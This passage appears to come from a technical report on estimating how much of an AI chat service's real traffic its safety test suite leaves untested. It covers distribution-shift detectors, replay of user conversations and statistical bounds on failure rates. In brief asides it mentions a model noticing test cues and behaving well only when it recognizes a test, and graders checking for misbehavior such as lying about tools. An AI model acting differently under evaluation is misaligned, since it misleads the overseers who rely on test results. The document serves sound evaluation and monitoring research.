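Red-teaming, in which people or attacker models try to make an AI system fail, is also an adaptive search. Red-teamers drop attacks that fail and write variations on those that work. Suppose a red team attacks the invented service 10,000 times, and 50 of those attacks are singletons. The Good–Turing estimate is 0.5%. At best, this estimates how often the same team, working in the same way, would next try a new kind of attack. It may be low only because the team is running out of ideas. If the team's leader told everyone to try something different, the number of singletons would rise, even though the service's users were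 sending the same conversations as before.

A red team's novelty rate therefore does not estimate the missing mass of traffic, even if the team records every attempt. It also does not describe what real attackers will try, because they run their own searches.

### Predicting new users and a later month

The most direct way to check an estimate is to predict how many new kinds will appear in other data and then count them. Vipulanandan and colleagues score estimators this way, using a block of data that played no part in the estimate. For chat traffic, the developer should split the data by user, because otherwise one person's conversations could end up in both parts and make the estimate look better than it is.

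The invented developer randomly assigns each user to one of two groups, which gives about 5,000 conversations per group. The first group's conversations include 250 singletons, so the developer predicts that 250/5,000 = 5.0% of the second group's conversations will be of kinds absent from the first. This is higher than the full sample's 3.0% because half the sample misses more traffic. The actual count is 260, or 5.2%. Chance could produce a difference of about one point, so the result is consistent with the prediction. In the sample of 2,500 users with four conversations each, the developer would have predicted zero and seen from the actual count that this was wrong.

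A split within one month can't show whether the estimate will hold the next month. *Assurance in Software Testing* recommends measuring adaptive bias by comparing predictions with what the fuzzer later finds, and the same comparison can detect changes in traffic. The developer keeps the matching rule and the original list of observed kinds, draws 2,000 random conversations from a later month, and predicts that 3.0% of them, or 60, will be of new kinds. A count from about 43 to 77 would be consistent with that prediction, allowing for error in both the prediction and the new count.

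Suppose the count is 90, or 4.5%. Since the prediction for new users within the original month was accurate, people have probably started sending new kinds of conversation. The developer should report 4.5% for the later month and add cases for the new kinds. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues study how well testers can predict discovery rates increasingly far into the future. The developer can repeat the check after one, three and six months to see how quickly the estimate goes out of date.

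The later-month check detects only kinds that were absent from the original sample. If dosage questions grew from 1% to 10% of traffic and requests for recipes fell by the same amount, the count of new kinds could stay at 60.

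## How distribution-shift detectors differ

A distribution shift is any difference between the probabilities of inputs in two settings, such as two months of traffic, or an evaluation suite and the traffic users send. A distribution-shift detector can therefore pick up a change that a count of new kinds of input misses. For example, dosage questions might grow from 1% to 10% of the invented service's traffic while recipe requests fall from 20% to 11%.

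A common measure of the size of a shift is the total variation distance. If *p*(*k*) and *q*(*k*) are the probabilities of kind *k* in the two settings, then

total variation distance = ½ × sum of |*p*(*k*) − *q*(*k*)| over all kinds.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between two settings in the probability of any group of inputs. Between the two months it is ½ × (9% + 9%) = 9%, so the untested share can change by at most 9 percentage points. That share stays at 12% if the suite covers both dosage questions and recipes, and rises to 21% if it covers recipes but not dosage questions.

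A shift can therefore be large while the untested share stays the same, even at zero. Suppose a shop's chatbot receives only delivery questions (90% of traffic) and refund requests (10%), and its suite has equal numbers of cases for each. The suite covers all of the traffic, so the untested share is zero, but the total variation distance between the suite and the traffic is 40%.

### Comparing two samples

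A two-sample test takes a random sample from each setting and tests the hypothesis that both settings have the same distribution. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the distributions were the same. Testers usually report a shift when the p-value is below 5%.

One popular test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The tester then calculates

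MMD² = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

The simplest kernel gives two inputs a similarity of 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026) uses such a kernel to compare how AI models choose tools, and notes that with enough samples it can detect any difference in the label distribution. For the shop, two random suite cases have the same label 50% of the time, two random conversations 82% of the time, and a random case and a random conversation 50% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.50 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32.

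To check whether chance could produce such a value, the tester can pool the two samples, split them at random many times, and recalculate MMD² for each split. If the original value is larger than 95% of the recalculated values, the p-value is below 5%. With 100 inputs from each side, an MMD² of 0.32 would be far larger than almost any value from a random split, so the tester would conclude that the inputs had shifted.

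For free text, testers usually measure similarity between embeddings. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that two-sample tests can give different results for different representations of the same data. An embedding that ignored language would hide a shift in traffic from English to Swahili, as would the invented developer's middle-level kinds.

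A tester can also train a classifier to distinguish suite cases from real conversations and measure its accuracy on equal numbers of new examples of each. If the distributions are the same, no classifier can be right more than half the time on average, so a clearly higher accuracy is evidence of a shift. The best classifier for the shop labels every delivery question as a real conversation and every refund request as a suite case. It is right for 90% of the real conversations and 50% of the suite cases, so its accuracy is 70%.

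*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) describes a more general version, which searches a family of classifiers for one that flags a significantly larger share of one sample than of the other. The margin of error has to cover every classifier in the family, because a long enough search would otherwise find a difference by chance.

These tests assume that each conversation is drawn independently. If a few users supplied most of the conversations in one sample, a test could report a shift only because those users have unusual interests.

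### Why classifier accuracy cannot bound the untested share

The total variation distance does give an upper limit on the untested share. The suite gives zero probability to inputs that match none of its cases, and traffic gives them a probability equal to the untested share. Since the distance is the largest difference for any group of inputs,

untested share ≤ total variation distance between suite and traffic.

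The shop's untested share is therefore at most 40%. In the invented service, 12% of traffic is untested, so the distance must be at least 12%.

To use this limit, a developer would need to know that the distance is small, and a classifier can only show that it is large. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy on equal numbers of cases and conversations, then

total variation distance ≥ 2*a* − 1.

The two sides are equal only for the best possible classifier. In the shop example, that classifier is right 70% of the time, which gives a distance of exactly 40%. A poorly trained one might be right 52% of the time, which shows only that the distance is between 4% and 100%, so the untested share could still be anything.

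High accuracy doesn't help either. A classifier might recognize test cases by their tidy punctuation and reach an accuracy of 95%. The distance between the two sets of texts would then be at least 90%, even if every conversation matched a case under the developer's rule. (An evaluated model might notice the same clues, which is a problem for estimates of the failure rate.)

A developer who knew what share of traffic belongs to each kind could calculate the distance exactly, but wouldn't need it to find the untested share. They could just add up the shares of the kinds without a test case.

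### Kaur's distances between benchmarks and real queries

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, but we can learn little about coverage from a distance like this.

Kaur also measured the distances between whole collections, using MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the embeddings onto many lines and averages how far the points on each line would have to move to turn one collection into the other. The distances between a benchmark and the real queries ranged from 0.014 to 0.020, and those between the two benchmarks ranged from 0.014 to 0.022.

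Kaur concludes that the benchmarks come from a narrow region of adversarial prompts and do not represent ordinary traffic. The similarity scores support this better than the distances do. If two collections of harmful requests are as far from each other as from everyday chat, the distances probably reflect style and format as well as subject.

None of these figures can be converted into a share of traffic left untested. The similarity scores are averages over many pairs, whereas coverage depends on the closest test case. Suppose a user's query is identical to one of AdvBench's 520 prompts and has a similarity of 0.05 to each of the others. Its average similarity is 0.052. A query with a similarity of 0.05 to all 520 prompts has nearly the same average, 0.050, even though it has no matching test case.

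The figures also can't be used to assess adversarial traffic. If nine of the 9,089 queries were real attacks and each had an exact match in a benchmark, the averages would barely change.

### Scoring one input at a time

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual one input is relative to reference data. The detector converts the input into an embedding, compares it with the reference data to calculate the score, and flags the input if the score is beyond a chosen threshold.

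Detectors commonly score an input by its Mahalanobis distance. For text, the detector averages the embeddings of all the tokens (the short pieces a language model divides text into) and measures how far this average lies from the center of the reference data. Distance counts for more in directions where the reference data vary little.

Averaging a text's token vectors can hide what is unusual about the text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens per text. In normal texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unusual texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs average to about (0, 0), so the averages can't distinguish them. The AP-OOD method learns which tokens to give more weight.

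Hofmann and colleagues set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of normal texts, then measure what share of unusual texts it also accepts. With a summarization model trained on one collection of news articles, their method accepted an average of 4.67% of texts from four other collections, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method. Their method accepted 12.88% of the articles from CNN and the Daily Mail but almost none of the Reddit posts. In a test with a translation model, it accepted 70.37% of the unusual texts.

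Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use out-of-distribution scores to find harmful prompts. Their reference data are about 40,000 safe prompts, and they score a new prompt by how its nearest neighbors are arranged in three embeddings. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark, then measure the share of safe prompts it wrongly flags. One version of the detector wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe prompts when the benchmark was harmful requests about code, 15.8% when it was AdvBench and 67.0% when it was HarmBench.

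Hofmann and colleagues use "FPR95" for the share of unusual texts that their detector accepts, while Ganguly and colleagues use it for the share of safe prompts that theirs flags. Ganguly and colleagues drew their safe test prompts from the same collections as their reference data, so harmless prompts from real users may differ more from that data and cause more false alarms.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores won't solve the underlying problem. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier hadn't needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its internal representations of the two overlapped. Scores based on a classifier's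 uncertainty have a different weakness, because a classifier trained on cats and dogs may be unsure about a blurry cat but quite sure that an airplane is a dog.

Even a perfect measure of how unusual a request is would not show whether the suite covered it. In the earlier shop example, the suite covered threats, which made up 1% of traffic, but not delivery questions, which made up 90%. A detector that used past traffic as its reference data would flag the tested threats and accept the untested delivery questions. The developer could use the suite as reference data instead, but the score would still depend on similarity in the embedding rather than on the matching rule.

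### What it takes to turn flags into a share

The fraction of traffic that a detector flags is not the untested share, because some flags are false alarms and some untested conversations get no flag. Suppose the detector flags 8% of the invented service's sample, and the developer knows that it flags 5% of tested conversations. The earlier correction for matcher errors then gives very different answers depending on how many of the untested conversations the detector catches:

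| Share of untested conversations flagged | Implied untested share |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 10% | 60% |

The developer therefore needs both error rates for real traffic. It can't get the detection rate from a benchmark of strange inputs, because the rate depends heavily on which inputs the benchmark contains. The developer would need a random sample of its own untested conversations, and finding them would already provide an estimate of the untested share, as it did when checking the matcher.

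A developer that knows a detector's false-alarm rate but not its detection rate can still calculate a minimum for the untested share of traffic by assuming the detector flags every untested conversation. If the detector flags 8% of all conversations and has a 5% false-alarm rate, the minimum is (8% − 5%)/(100% − 5%) = 3.2%.

### Estimating the proportion of novel data

Blanchard and colleagues turn this minimum into a general method for estimating how much of a sample is new. They start with a reference sample of familiar data and a second, unlabeled sample. They treat the second sample as a mixture, in which a proportion π comes from an unknown novel distribution and the rest comes from the reference distribution. For any classifier that flags possible novelties,

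π ≥ 1 − (share of the unlabeled sample not flagged)/(share of the reference sample not flagged).

For the detector above, this is 1 − 0.92/0.95 = 3.2%, as before. Blanchard and colleagues adjust both shares for sampling error, then search for the classifier that gives the highest minimum. With enough data and a flexible enough family of classifiers, the result converges to the smallest proportion of novel data that could explain the difference between the samples. They settle for the smallest proportion because some of the novel data might look exactly like the reference data, which makes the true proportion impossible to identify without further assumptions.

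With the shop's suite as the reference sample, the method estimates that 80% of the traffic is novel, although the suite covers all of it. The best classifier flags every delivery question, which leaves 10% of traffic and 50% of the suite unflagged, so the estimated proportion of novel data is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80.

The 80% counted as novel consists entirely of delivery questions, which the suite already covers. The calculation is correct, since a mixture of 20% suite cases and 80% extra delivery questions matches the proportions of traffic exactly, and no mixture with a smaller novel part does. But the method assumes that familiar inputs keep their proportions from the reference sample, and evaluation suites are deliberately built with different proportions.

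Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, explain that the largest possible familiar share is found by dividing each group of inputs' probability in deployment by its probability in testing and taking the smallest result. For the shop, the ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for deliveries and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for refunds, so at most 20% of traffic can be familiar.

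A single rare kind can therefore determine the whole estimate. Suppose 80 of the invented service's 8,000 cases, or 1%, test a kind of attack that makes up 0.001% of traffic. The ratio for this kind is 0.001, so the novel proportion is at least 99.9%, whatever the other 7,920 cases contain.

Using an earlier month of traffic as the reference sample avoids the effects of a deliberately unbalanced suite, but ordinary changes in traffic can still produce a high estimate of novelty. If recipe requests fall from 20% to 11% of traffic and dosage questions increase to make up the difference, the ratio of the later recipe share to the earlier one is 0.55. The method would then estimate that 45% of the later month's traffic is novel, although no new kind of request has appeared.

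The true novel proportion is always at least as large as the total variation distance, which is at least as large as the untested share. For the shop, the three figures are 80%, 40% and 0%. Blanchard and colleagues' method guarantees only a minimum for the novel proportion, so its estimate can't serve as a cautious upper limit on the untested share. They prove that no useful upper confidence limit can work for every distribution, because novel data can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from familiar data. An upper limit is possible when the set of possible inputs is finite, such as a fixed list of 2,000 kinds, but the developer can then count the untested conversations directly.

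To avoid the problem of changed proportions, Sanderson and Scott use a separate reference sample for each known class. They estimate how much of the new data belongs to each class and attribute the remainder to a class with no reference sample. For the shop, the estimates would be 90% for deliveries, 10% for refunds and 0% for anything new.

The method assumes that every class includes some inputs that could not be mistaken for those of another class. It also needs a representative sample of each class, and the invented suite averages only four cases per kind. It would suit a service with a few broad classes and many examples of each, especially if the classes overlap too much for software to sort every conversation correctly. When a matching rule assigns each conversation to exactly one kind, the method reduces to an ordinary count.

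### Monitoring a live service

A monitor repeats a comparison as new traffic arrives and raises an alarm when it finds a change. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, use one to detect attempts to copy a language model. The attacker sends many queries and trains another model on the answers. Each query may look ordinary, but together they can change the mix of traffic.

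Their detector embeds 1,500 incoming queries and calculates MMD² between these and each of 20 random batches of past legitimate queries. It raises an alarm if the average is higher than 95% of the values from comparisons between two legitimate batches. It raised an alarm 59.0% of the time when 5% of the incoming queries came from attackers, 93.7% when 10% did, and 100% when 25% did.

The detector raised false alarms for 0.3% of legitimate batches. This is well below the 5% that the threshold might suggest, probably because an average over 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. Even at this rate, a service that checked one independent batch a day would have about a 67% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

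A formal sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Suppose dosage questions normally make up 1% of conversations, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 2%. The monitor starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.02/0.01 = 2 after each dosage question and by 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99 after any other conversation. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

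If the share remains at 1%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the monitor runs. If the share is 2% from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 800 conversations on average. If the share rises only after a long period at 1%, the score will be close to zero by then and take much longer to reach 20. A developer who wants to detect later changes quickly has to restart the monitor from time to time, and every restart adds some risk of a false alarm.

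Real traffic also changes for harmless reasons. Liu and colleagues measured their false-alarm rate on legitimate queries drawn at random from the same collections as the reference queries, so the rate doesn't account for gradual changes in what users ask. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) shows that such changes can be large. It compares groups of English prompts from WildChat using MAUVE, an embedding-based similarity score from 0 to 1.

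| Groups compared | Average MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Random samples of all English prompts | 0.96 |
| Users who differ in when they joined or how much they write | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 |
| Different places | 0.05 |

A score of 0.05 could arise because people in Paris and California ask the same kinds of question in different proportions or with different phrasing. It does not mean that 95% of the prompts from one place have no counterpart in the other.

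The scores also don't reliably indicate how much a shift matters. Seegmiller and Preum trained models on one group's prompts and had another AI model compare their answers with those of rival models trained on the target group's prompts. Models trained on earlier periods lost about 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on a different group of users lost about 87% and won 2%, although the similarity score for user groups was slightly higher. This gap may be partly because the rival models in the comparisons over time were also trained on earlier prompts, which made the two models more alike.

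### When a detector finds nothing

A test that finds no shift may have missed a small one. Suppose the invented suite covered everything in last month's traffic, and a new kind of conversation makes up 0.1% of this month's. The developer compares 10,000 conversations from each month using MMD² with the kernel that checks whether two conversations are of the same kind. If the rest of the traffic consists of 100 equally common kinds, the new kind raises MMD² by about 0.000001, but chance typically changes it by about 0.000028, so the test would report a shift hardly more often than if nothing had changed.

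A direct count would find about ten conversations that match no case, usually between four and 17. The count is more sensitive because the developer knows exactly what the suite contains, so even one unmatched conversation shows that something is untested. This advantage depends on accurate matching. A matcher that wrongly flagged 4% of tested conversations as untested would hide those ten among about 400 false alarms.

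A test can also correctly report no shift when much of the traffic is untested. Suppose 100 common kinds of conversation make up half of all traffic, and 100,000 equally rare kinds make up the other half. The developer builds a suite from 8,000 random conversations. The suite will almost certainly include all the common kinds, but it will miss about 96% of the rare ones, so the missing mass is about 48%. If the developer then compares the suite with another 10,000 random conversations, a two-sample test at the 5% level will correctly report no shift about 95% of the time, because both samples come from the same traffic.

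This result is consistent with the upper limit on the untested share. The test uses the 8,000 cases as evidence about the distribution they came from, which is identical to the distribution of traffic. The limit instead depends on the distance between traffic and the 8,000 cases themselves, which is at least 48%. Pal and colleagues make the same argument for systems in general. They add that a system may receive few inputs that look out of distribution and still have far too little data on many rare but valid ones.

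### Using detectors and coverage estimates together

| Question | Method | Data needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sets of inputs have different distributions? | Two-sample test | A random sample from each | A p-value |
| How unusual is this input? | Out-of-distribution score | Reference data and the input | A score, or a flag if there is a threshold |
| Has traffic changed since monitoring began? | Sequential monitor | Reference data and a continuing stream of traffic | An alarm |
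| How much novel data would explain the difference between two samples? | Novelty-proportion estimator | A reference sample and an unlabeled sample | A minimum proportion |
| How much traffic matches no test case? | Direct count | A fixed suite, a matching rule and a random traffic sample | The untested share, with a confidence interval |
| How much traffic belongs to kinds absent from a sample? | Good–Turing estimator | A random traffic sample sorted into kinds | The missing mass, with a margin of error |

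Pal and colleagues suggest estimating coverage before deployment and monitoring for shifts afterward. Estimating coverage requires a random sample of traffic that resembles what the new system will receive. A developer replacing an existing chatbot can use recent logs, but one launching a new product may have to wait for a limited release.

The hypothetical developer has an estimated untested share of 12%, so it can run a monitor between counts. If the monitor raises an alarm, the developer draws a new random sample and counts again with the same suite and matching rule. When dosage questions grow from 1% to 10% of traffic, the new count shows whether the untested share is still 12% or has risen to 21%. Even if the share is still 12%, the developer should check how well the system handles dosage questions, because any failures now affect ten times as many conversations.

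The developer should also repeat the count on a fixed schedule, whether or not the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor can miss a large shift, and even a small shift can include new and dangerous kinds of conversation.

Out-of-distribution scores can help the developer find conversations that deserve new test cases. Suppose 40% of the highest-scoring 5% of conversations are untested, compared with about 10.5% of the rest. Reviewers who read 2,000 high-scoring conversations would find about 800 untested ones, while 2,000 drawn at random would contain about 240. But the high-scoring group contains only about a sixth of all untested traffic, so the developer has to keep sampling from the other 95% and weight the two groups by their true sizes when estimating the untested share.

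## From the untested share to a failure rate

The invented developer knows that 12% of traffic matches no test case, but not how often the system behaves unsafely. If *u* is the untested share, then

failure rate = (1 − *u*) × (failure rate on tested traffic) + *u* × (failure rate on untested traffic).

For example, if the system fails on 0.01% of tested conversations and 0.5% of untested ones, the overall failure rate is 0.88 × 0.01% + 0.12 × 0.5% = 0.069%. That is about 34,400 failed conversations a month, 87% of them from the untested part.

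The suite provides evidence about the tested part only. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance that *N* independent tests all pass is (1 − *q*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*N* (the rule of three again). Suppose the system passes all 8,000 cases, and suppose, generously, that the cases are as good as random draws from tested traffic. The failure rate on tested traffic is then below 3/8,000, or 0.037%. The rate on untested traffic could still be anything up to 100%, so the worst case for all traffic is

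0.88 × 0.037% + 0.12 × 100% = 12.03%.

Another 8,000 clean cases of the same kinds would lower this only to 12.02%.

Nobody expects every untested conversation to fail, but a lower figure requires an assumption about how the failure rates of tested and untested conversations are related, as Kaur pointed out for benchmarks. If the developer can argue, using evidence from outside the suite, that untested conversations fail at most ten times as often as tested ones, the bound drops to (0.88 + 0.12 × 10) × 0.037% = 0.078%. If the multiplier is 100, the bound is 0.48%.

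### When tests and traffic have different proportions

A real evaluation suite rarely contains each kind of conversation in the same proportion as the traffic it covers. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) work out what a test with no failures implies about the failure rate in that case. They apply this to the protection system of a nuclear power station, which has to shut down the reactor when something goes wrong. Each event that calls for a shutdown is a demand, and different types of event form separate classes, much like kinds of conversation. At Sizewell B in the UK, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that the main protection system fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

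Let *p*(*i*) be the share of real demands in class *i*, *n*(*i*) the number of clean tests in that class, and *q*(*i*) its unknown failure probability. The overall failure rate is the sum of *p*(*i*) × *q*(*i*). Bishop and Povyakalo consider every combination of failure probabilities that would give the tests at least a 5% chance of all passing, and look for the combination with the highest overall failure rate. A slightly cautious approximation reduces the 5% condition to

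sum of *n*(*i*) × *q*(*i*) ≤ 3 (more precisely, 2.996).

This condition works like a budget. Raising a class's failure probability from 0 to 1 costs *n*(*i*) and adds *p*(*i*) to the overall rate, so the worst case spends the budget first on the class with the fewest tests for its share of demands. If that class has at least three tests, it uses up the whole budget, and

failure rate ≤ 3 × the largest value of *p*(*i*)/*n*(*i*).

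A class with no tests has no results to limit its failure probability, so the bound sets that probability to 1 and includes the class's full share of traffic. This accounts for the 12% in the service's worst case. Classes with few tests can add to it. Two clean tests rule out only failure probabilities above 78%, so a class with two clean tests and 2% of traffic would raise the worst case to about 13.6%.

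Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with five classes and 3,000 clean tests:

| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | Share of demands after a change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% |

When real demands have the same proportions as the tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0998%. After the change in use it is 4.01%, although the system is the same and no test has failed. The bound rises because class 3 now makes up 10.2% of demands but has had only six tests. Six tests without a failure can't rule out a failure probability of 39% in that class, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%. The approximate formula gives 5.09%, which is somewhat too high. An older formula by Ehrenberger gives 0.207%, about a nineteenth of the correct bound.

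The remedy is to add tests to the classes that might grow. With 300 more tests in class 3, a ten-point rise in any one class brings the bound to at most about 0.23%, and the worst case is a rise in class 1. With 300 more tests in every class, the bound stays at 0.1% for any rise of up to ten points.

Extra tests help only with kinds of traffic that someone has identified. After the hypothetical developer adds tests for every new kind in its traffic sample, about 2.4% of traffic remains untested, so the worst-case failure rate is still roughly 2.5%.

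### Replaying a random sample

Random replay also covers kinds of conversation that nobody has identified. Suppose the developer draws 25,000 new conversations at random and replays them with the model it plans to release. It regenerates the response to each user message and counts the conversation as a failure if any new response is unsafe. About 3,000 of the conversations are of untested kinds, and the judges find no failures among the 25,000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate for all traffic is then 3/25,000 = 0.012%, or 6,000 conversations a month.

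This calculation doesn't use the untested share or a matching rule. The sample contains tested and untested kinds in their natural proportions, so it measures the overall rate directly. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives the same result, since 0.88/22,000 and 0.12/3,000 both equal 1/25,000. Adding the 8,000 clean suite cases would not lower the bound, because they add no evidence about the untested part.

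The bound applies to the average over all traffic, and the failure rate for a rare kind of conversation can be much higher. A kind that makes up one conversation in 100,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing in the sample. The model could fail on every one, 500 times a month, without contradicting the result. For the untested part as a whole, 3,000 conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.1%.

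A single failure among the 25,000 would raise the bound to 0.019%, or about 9,500 conversations a month.

### When the untested share still matters

Some developers can't replay traffic. A new product has no logs, and a contract may forbid using a customer's conversations. Agent traffic is difficult to replay because agents' actions depend on files, accounts and websites that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm that the developer wants to measure.

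One solution is to have another model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge model the real continuation of a run and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. Few outside evaluators could assemble all of that. Without a realistic replay, the developer has to rely on the split between tested and untested traffic, and needs some other argument about the untested part.

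The untested share also helps when judging is expensive, for example because doctors have to read the responses. The developer's original traffic sample contains 1,200 conversations that match nothing in the suite. If the developer replays only those and finds no failures, the two ratios in Bishop and Povyakalo's formula are 0.88/8,000 = 0.00011 for tested traffic and 0.12/1,200 = 0.00010 for untested traffic. The bound on the failure rate is three times the larger ratio, or about 0.00033.

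| Clean results | 95% bound on the failure rate | Conversations a month |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 suite cases | 12.03% | 6.0 million |
| 8,000 suite cases and 1,200 untested conversations | 0.033% | 16,500 |
| 25,000 random conversations | 0.012% | 6,000 |

Random replay would need about 9,100 judgments to reach the bound in the second row, so knowing which conversations are untested saves almost 8,000 of them. The saving depends on the generous assumption that the suite cases are as good as random draws from tested traffic. A developer who doubts that assumption should use random replay.

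The same ratio can guide the choice of new tests. A new test lowers the bound most when it covers the kind with the most traffic per existing test, but kinds where failures do serious harm may deserve more tests than their traffic alone would justify.

### What a clean result assumes

Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, sets for using the simple bound. The tests must have the same distribution as real use, they must be independent, any failure must be detectable, and there must be more than 100 tests and no failures. A reactor protection system meets most of these conditions easily. It resets after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next, and the right response to every simulated emergency is to shut down, so failures are easy to detect. Failures are harder to detect in a chat assistant because it has no single right response.

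If the judges miss half of all failures, the service's bound doubles to 0.024%. If they can't recognize some type of failure at all, no number of clean replays can bound its rate. The bound also doubles if untested kinds grow from 12% to 24% of traffic after the replay, because the 3,000 clean conversations then represent twice the share of traffic. If a few users supplied many of the sampled conversations, the sample provides less evidence than its size suggests.

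Bayesian methods let an assessor include doubts like these in the calculation. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the probability that the next *m* demands all pass after *k* clean tests is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1). After 4,602 clean tests, there is a 99% chance that the next 46 demands all pass.

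Few assessors could defend a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the beliefs that an assessor can justify, and finds the most pessimistic result from any prior consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies it to the same example. The assessor states how likely the failure rate is to be below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, or higher. Even when these three probabilities agree with the uniform prior, the assessor needs 46,861 clean tests instead of 4,602. The worst prior puts nearly all its weight on a failure rate of about 0.024%, which is high enough to put the next 46 demands at risk of a failure but low enough that the system is more likely to pass the tests than it would be at a higher rate.

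Salako and Muhammad also discuss what to do after a failure. Developers may want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero, or they can follow a more cautious rule from Littlewood and Wright, which keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing. Under that rule, with the uniform prior, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 tests to 9,229. A developer who retrains a model after a failed replay faces the same choice.

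In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that if an assessor gives even a small probability to positive correlation between test results, the worst-case confidence in the system rises at first as passed tests accumulate, then falls toward zero. In their model, one failure can make the next more likely. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so a system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

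In an invented example, a developer assigns probabilities before testing: 47.5% that the system is good and fails once in 100,000 conversations, and 47.5% that it is bad and fails once in 1,000. The remaining 5% is the probability that the system is bad and the judge never notices a failure.

| Clean tests | Probability that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 78% |
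| 300,000 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% |

The first 10,000 clean results practically rule out a bad system with a working judge. But even the good system should fail about ten times in a million tests, so a million clean results suggest that the judge is broken. Salako and Zhao say that faulty judging or unrepresentatively easy tests could cause such a run, and they want assessors to rule out such problems before relying on a clean record. The hypothetical developer could mix known unsafe responses into the replayed ones and check that the judges catch them.

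A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would also produce clean results that are weak evidence of its real failure rate. Replaying conversations from real users should make the model less likely to recognize the test.

### OpenAI's test of replay

Williams and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how well replay predicts real failure rates. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The study has the exclusions described earlier, such as enterprise customers and conversations with files, and it covers only the "Thinking" versions of the models.

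GPT-5 graders checked each replayed response for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concern misaligned behavior, such as inventing facts or lying about tools. After each model's release, the same graders measured how often each kind of misbehavior occurred in real use.

Replay usually predicted correctly whether a problem would become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. With the other categories included, replay was right 84% of the time. Its advantage on disallowed content was smaller when small changes were also counted, with replay right in 20 of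 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The researchers registered their predictions and three hypotheses for GPT-5.4 in advance. They filed new predictions, based on a more realistic replay, after the model's release but before they looked at the real rates.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Replay predicts rates better than assuming that the previous model's rates will continue | Not supported: better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (*p* = 0.66) |
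| Replay predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts | Better in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047) |
| No new type of misaligned behavior occurs in 0.003% or more of traffic | Consistent with the data |

Williams and colleagues don't treat the second result as confirmatory, even though it looks like a success, because they found and corrected an error after seeing the outcomes. The error had made the Challenging Prompts predictions too weak. Before correction, replay had won in 8 of 9 categories, with a *p*-value of 0.006.

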